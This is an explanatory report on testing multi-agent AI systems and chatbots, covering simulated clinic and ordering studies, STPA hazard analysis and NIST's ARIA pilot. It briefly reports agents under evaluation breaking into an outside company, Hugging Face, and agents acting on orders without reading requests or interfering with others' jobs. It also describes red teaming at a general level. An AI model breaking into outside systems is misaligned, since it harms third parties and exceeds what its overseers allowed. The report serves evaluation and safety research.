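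No single remedy worked everywhere. Having a team lead improved results on the computing budget, but allowing only a lead to complete a group order barely helped. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, 47.4% honoured the request with a lead in charge, compared with 45.5% with no change. A rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the share to 73.1%. In most of the original runs, someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the agent often checked out before reading it.

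At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's team success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above its coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator didn't receive the new instructions, so this doesn't show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator. A coordinator may not be an option anyway. People's agents may come from different companies, and an agent that serves everyone would see all their private requests and have to decide whose to put first. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework, prepared for the Australian government, on agents that work across organisational boundaries.

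Both studies are themselves simulations, since the sepsis patients were synthetic and the clinic's callers gave scripted answers. Paliskara and colleagues selected clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle about 80% of the time, which ensured the task was feasible but favoured coordinators. They used a language model to judge whether one agent had interfered with another user's job without consent, and didn't check its judgments against people's.

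The studies can still show that good results from a single agent don't guarantee good results from a team, because a few clear counterexamples are enough. They can also help developers choose which safeguards to try first. They can't estimate how often agents in a real clinic would harm someone, or how agents from several companies would behave together, since Srinivasan and colleagues built each team from copies of one Claude model. They also don't show that teams are always worse. In a test by Anthropic, 45 cooperating agents found 266 security flaws in software, while agents working separately found 21. The team used about four times as much computing and could search more of the code, but only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so each method found flaws the other missed.

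### Mapping hazards with STPA

A simulation tests only the situations its designers thought to include. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding dangerous situations systematically, ideally before anyone builds the system. Engineers use it in aviation and other high-hazard industries, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that researchers have recently begun applying it to the most advanced AI systems. STPA assumes that accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken.

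The analysis has four steps. For the clinic with three agents, the analysts would begin by listing the losses that the clinic wants to prevent, such as injury to a patient, missed care or a leak of private information. They would then describe hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard would be that a patient on warfarin takes an antibiotic that interacts with it and has no prompt blood test. Reversing this hazard gives the safety requirement that any such patient must have a prompt test.

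The second step is to map who controls what and what information each controller gets back. The booking agent controls the calendar. The ordering agent sends prescriptions to a pharmacy after a doctor approves them. The translation agent controls neither, but the other two agents depend on what it passes on. The map might show that the ordering agent receives no information about medicines prescribed by an outside dentist. Leveson and Thomas also warn that responsibility can become diffuse when several controllers act independently on one process. The clinic's map would show this problem if two agents could change the same prescription.

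Next, the analysts list unsafe actions. The handbook gives four ways in which an action can be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it | The booking agent doesn't arrange a blood test after a patient on warfarin starts metronidazole |
| The agent takes it in the wrong circumstances | The ordering agent renews the usual warfarin dose while the patient is taking metronidazole |
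| The timing or order is wrong | The booking agent cancels a routine appointment before finding that patient another |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The ordering agent keeps a repeat prescription running after the doctor has ended the treatment |

The last step is to trace how each unsafe action could happen. In one version of the warfarin case, the daughter speaks Tigrinya. The translation agent renders her words correctly, including the remark about her father's antibiotic. The booking agent files the whole call in her record, because she is the caller, and deals with her inhaler. When the father's warfarin is due for renewal, the ordering agent checks his record and finds no new medicine. He is still in danger even though all three agents have done what their separate tests required.

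The analysis also suggests remedies. The clinic could require that any information about another patient go into that patient's record, and make one agent or member of staff responsible for checking new medicines before each renewal. It could then use the daughter's call to test all three connected agents and see whether the father gets his appointment.

Sources disagree about how much work STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas, who are leading proponents of the method, write that it has found more causes of accidents than older methods, at much lower cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labour-intensive and its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. Both may be right if STPA costs less than older hazard analyses but far more than running a benchmark. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers working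 part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That seems a good return, although it is easier to say afterwards what an analysis would have prevented.

STPA is designed to examine the worst case and doesn't estimate how often a hazard will occur. The clinic would still need simulations and field trials to find out which of its unsafe actions are common.

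### People who never chose the system

A clinic's first list of stakeholders would probably include its patients, doctors and receptionists, but the unsafe actions affect others too. A routine patient may lose an appointment to someone more urgent. The daughter called about an inhaler, but her remark matters to her father's treatment. A pharmacist receives the agent's orders, and if the agent orders too much of a scarce medicine, the pharmacy's other customers may go without. None of these people chose to use the clinic's agents, and some may never learn that the agents exist.

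An evaluation can count harm to such people even if they take no part in it. Paliskara and colleagues did this in their simulated clinic by requiring a new appointment for every displaced patient. If the score had covered only urgent patients, an agent that cancelled a routine appointment and never rebooked it would have counted as successful.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to a calendar agent that reschedules meetings and emails the people invited. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting but reveals the reason to the user's colleagues. The designers distinguish direct stakeholders, such as the user, from indirect ones, such as the colleagues. For each group, they list what its members value, identify the losses to avoid,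 and write rules to prevent them. Software outside the agent could enforce these rules, for example by blocking emails that contain private details.

This is a practical way to include outsiders in the design, but the designers decide what the outsiders value. The designers reasonably assume that colleagues want prompt notice of changes. An actual colleague might also object to an agent that moves everyone's meetings to suit its owner.

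Leveson and Thomas go further in principle. They write that stakeholders must identify the losses before the analysis begins, and list management, government regulations and customers as possible sources. A regulator may protect people who are not customers, but managers and customers have less reason to think of them. The clinic could ask a patients' group to represent people who lose appointments, and a local pharmacist to represent those who depend on the same stock. The Amsterdam council shows that such representatives may also want to say whether the system should exist.

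It is harder to find a representative for people when nobody expects to affect them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that had no say in the test that harmed it. Evaluators can't consult every organisation an agent might reach, but they could ask a few security staff from outside companies to review the test plan. An independent board, like the one that monitored the Kenyan trial, could speak for outsiders during a test if it had a duty to consider them and the power to stop the test.

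## A US government trial of three kinds of testing

The studies of agent teams relied on synthetic patients and scripted callers, so they couldn't show how the agents would perform with real people. An evaluator who tests one system in several ways can at least see whether the results agree. NIST, the US standards institute, tried this in autumn 2024 in the pilot of the research programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The pilot tested chatbots at three levels. In model testing, a script sent fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make a chatbot break its rules, and in field testing, people used it for an everyday task.

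NIST went beyond benchmarks because a system can do its job well and still cause harm. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) call benchmarks invaluable while developers are building a model, but also want evidence of what happens when people use it. ARIA covers two of the three layers that Weidinger and colleagues proposed, capability and human interaction. It leaves the third, systemic effects such as those on the workforce, for possible later rounds.

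### Harmless stand-ins for serious risks

NIST did not want to test with real personal data, so it designed scenarios with harmless content. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes three such scenarios.

| Scenario | The chatbot's task | What it must not do | Risk it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a television series | Reveal twists or endings | Leaks of private or dangerous information |
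| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that suit the user | Include foods the user has ruled out | Worse service for some groups of users |
| Pathfinder | Help plan a trip | State false travel facts with confidence | Convincing falsehoods |

Withholding permitted information also broke the rules, so a chatbot couldn't pass by refusing every request.

Spoilers are a questionable proxy for dangerous information, because companies train their models to refuse requests for weapons instructions but have much less reason to protect TV plots. The meal planner comes closest to a real hazard, since a recipe containing nuts could kill someone with a nut allergy.

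### Chatbots and testers

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), the report on the pilot, describes seven applications submitted by five organisations. Testers used all seven through a NIST interface and were not supposed to know which application they were using. This made the tests more uniform, but it also meant that nobody tested a company's own chat page, which can give different answers from the same model. The applications also could not keep information about a user after a session ended, so the pilot couldn't detect habits or dependence that build up over weeks.

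The scripts for model testing were short. Those NIST (2025) published with the report contain three prompts about the series *Friends*, five about a trip to Baltimore and eight about a Fourth of July barbecue. In the barbecue script, the user asks for hamburgers and hot dogs, then changes the requirements to suit a vegetarian, a $50 budget, a nut allergy and a guest with coeliac disease. In one prompt, the user asks for the food "the more raw, the better".

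Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, ran the red teaming. Anyone aged 18 or over who lived in the United States could join, and Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled. The researchers wanted a broad group because a company's own red team may lack diversity and focus on the company's list of harms rather than the harms users would describe. Afterwards, red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and whether it was obvious when an attack worked. NIST also asked whether they had seen harmful results outside the scenario. That question could reveal dangers nobody had predicted, and very few of the safety benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed are designed to find these.

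The field testers were a narrower group. The plan was to use unpaid volunteers from the federal government and pay participants only in later rounds. The testers first chatted about any topic they liked, then asked about a series, a meal and a trip they chose, for as long as they wanted. They rated the information on seven-point scales, such as from inaccurate to accurate, and recorded whether they had received forbidden content. They were also asked how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

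*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives results for three of the applications, based partly on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Nineteen is very few for a safety study. Even if all 19 had used the same chatbot, a problem that affects 15% of users would have had about a 5% chance of affecting none of them. The group was also too small to show whether a meal planner serves some kinds of people worse than others, which was the risk represented by the meal planner scenario. NIST planned to have thousands of field testers in the full programme. With 3,000, a problem that affects one user in 1,000 would have about the same 5% chance of affecting none of them.

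### From conversations to a tree of scores

Seven trained annotators read 508 conversations from the pilot and made 1,582 annotations. They judged whether a chatbot had broken a rule, whether its information was useful and up to date, and how natural the conversation was. Annotators reached the question of whether a rule had been broken in 741 cases, and in 111 of those (15%) they couldn't tell.

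NIST developed the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) to combine the annotations with the questionnaires. It is meant to measure how well an application keeps working across real settings and users' expectations. CoRIx converts all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk, despite the index's name.

The index is what Greenberg and colleagues call a measurement tree. Individual judgments sit at the bottom, and each higher point summarises the points directly below it using a rule the designers choose, such as the mean or the maximum. At the top is one overall score, which a reader can trace back to the individual judgments. In this invented example, three annotators and three users score the risk from each of two meal planners.

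| | Planner X | Planner Y |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' scores | 7, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Annotators' mean | 8 | 5 |
| Users' scores | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Users' mean | 2 | 5 |
| Top of the tree, using the mean | 5 | 5 |
| Top of the tree, using the maximum | 8 | 5 |

If the designers use the mean at the top, both planners score five and look equally risky. A buyer who saw only those scores would miss that X's users may be happy with recipes in which annotators have spotted a hidden allergen, while everyone agrees that Y is mediocre. Using the maximum separates the planners, but it also lets one harsh group of judges determine the result.

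Greenberg and colleagues show that trees of the same design have only a partial order. One tree ranks above another only if its scores are at least as high at every point, so some pairs have no overall ranking. Annotators rated X as riskier than Y, but users rated X as safer, so neither ranks above the other.

The pilot used both rules. With A for the annotators' score, U for the testers' own score, and MT, RT and FT for the three levels of testing, the index is

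$$\text{CoRIx} = \max\left(A_{MT},\; \frac{A_{RT} + U_{RT}}{2},\; \frac{A_{FT} + U_{FT}}{2}\right)$$

Model testing has no U because no person took part in the conversation. Because the index takes the maximum across levels, a good result at one level cannot cancel a bad result at another. Within a level, though, it averages annotators and testers, so Planner X's 8 and 2 would enter the index as a 5. A reader would have to look one step further down the tree to find the disagreement.

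### Where the levels agreed and differed

The table gives the published scores. Each column combines a different application with a different task, so NIST warns against comparing columns.

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, red teamers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
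| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| CoRIx | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Red teaming produced the highest score for the travel planner, field testing for the TV guide and model testing for the meal planner. An evaluator who ran only one kind of test would have missed the worst result for two of the three. Model testing gave the most favourable result for the travel planner and the TV guide but the least favourable for the meal planner, so no fixed correction would work here either.

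Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may have handled scripted prompts badly, or the script may not have resembled the way people plan meals. The detailed scores make the first explanation unlikely. Annotators answered the same five questions about the scripted and field conversations, and they too found far fewer problems in the field conversations, with an average score of 2.84 compared with 6.30 for the scripted ones. The difference must therefore lie mostly in the conversations or in chance. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores came from small samples. Because the index takes the maximum, a handful of scripted prompts about a barbecue determined the meal planner's overall score.

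For the TV guide, users were harsher than annotators. They scored it 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, which seems to be the middle of the seven-point scale. They gave it 0 for revealing spoilers, while annotators who read the field conversations scored it 3.26 for broken rules. Users who hadn't seen a series may not have recognised a spoiler. But the chatbot may also have withheld harmless information, which annotators would count as a broken rule and users would find unhelpful. Revealing spoilers and withholding harmless information need opposite fixes, so a developer would have to read the conversations to know which one to make.

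Greenberg and colleagues list superfluous information among the problems that recurred across the applications, but its scores are suspiciously close for different chatbots doing different tasks. All three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. The whole pilot produced only 65 annotations in the category that includes the question about superfluous information, so the match may come from sparse data or the method of scoring.

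Greenberg and colleagues don't rank the applications, because the index has no estimate of uncertainty yet. They also haven't formally validated the index. NIST plans to cover seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, but the pilot scored only one, how valid and reliable the applications were. NIST matched the questions to this characteristic after the testing, and intends to do so in advance next time.

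The pilot came closest to measuring what people do when it asked whether users would cook the meal or take the trip, but the published index leaves that question out. Even that question measures only what users intend to do. A volunteer who received a dangerous recipe could close the window, and nobody missed a train because of a false train time. NIST describes field testing as "pseudo-real world conditions", which seems accurate.

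### ARIA and the benchmark guidelines in 2026

NIST planned to start a full evaluation in spring 2025, but it doesn't seem to have published one. In June 2026 its online library, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only material about the pilot, general guides to the programme and a workshop from November 2024. In August 2026 NIST asked for comments on a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a structured approach to assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. In September it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. These documents give other organisations more guidance on how to run such tests, but the evidence from NIST's own testers still comes from a small pilot.

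ARIA doesn't certify products. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe such complex AI systems. According to the article, later versions of ARIA will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

Encarnación and colleagues note that another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released draft guidelines in January 2026 for evaluating language models with automated benchmarks. NIST recommends such benchmarks to evaluators short of time or money. They correspond most closely to ARIA's model testing, but even in that part of the ARIA pilot, people judged every answer. ARIA is better suited to an organisation deciding whether a particular application is fit for its users.

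NIST's research on benchmarks also deals with a weakness of the ARIA pilot. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, NIST warned that some ways of computing benchmark results give invalid estimates of uncertainty. A developer can reduce random error in a benchmark score at little cost by running more questions, or the same ones again, but reducing it in a field test means recruiting more people. Even a very precise score on the barbecue script would have been a poor guide to how the meal planner did with its users.

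### Cost and speed

The pilot's testing ended at the end of October 2024, and the report came out in November 2025. By then the tested applications were at least a year old, so their scores were of little use to anyone choosing a chatbot. Scripted tests can avoid this delay because they can be run on a new version the day it is released.

Human judgment probably wasn't the main cause of the delay. If each of the 1,582 annotations took ten minutes, the seven annotators would have needed about a working week each. NIST was also developing a new index, much of which a second evaluation could reuse. The full programme would be much larger, with hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. Schwartz and colleagues expect annotation to need less labour over time, but they warn that automating such work can lose detail about the context without anyone noticing.

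Developers could run scripted tests on every update and bring back human testers only when the product, its users or its purpose changes substantially. What people ask and which mistakes they overlook probably change more slowly than the models do, so conversations from a field test could supply more realistic prompts for later scripts. Kennedy and colleagues report that red teaming in a related exercise in Singapore, also in late 2024, similarly produced useful data for building new benchmarks. That exercise covered nine countries and languages, while the ARIA pilot was in English only.
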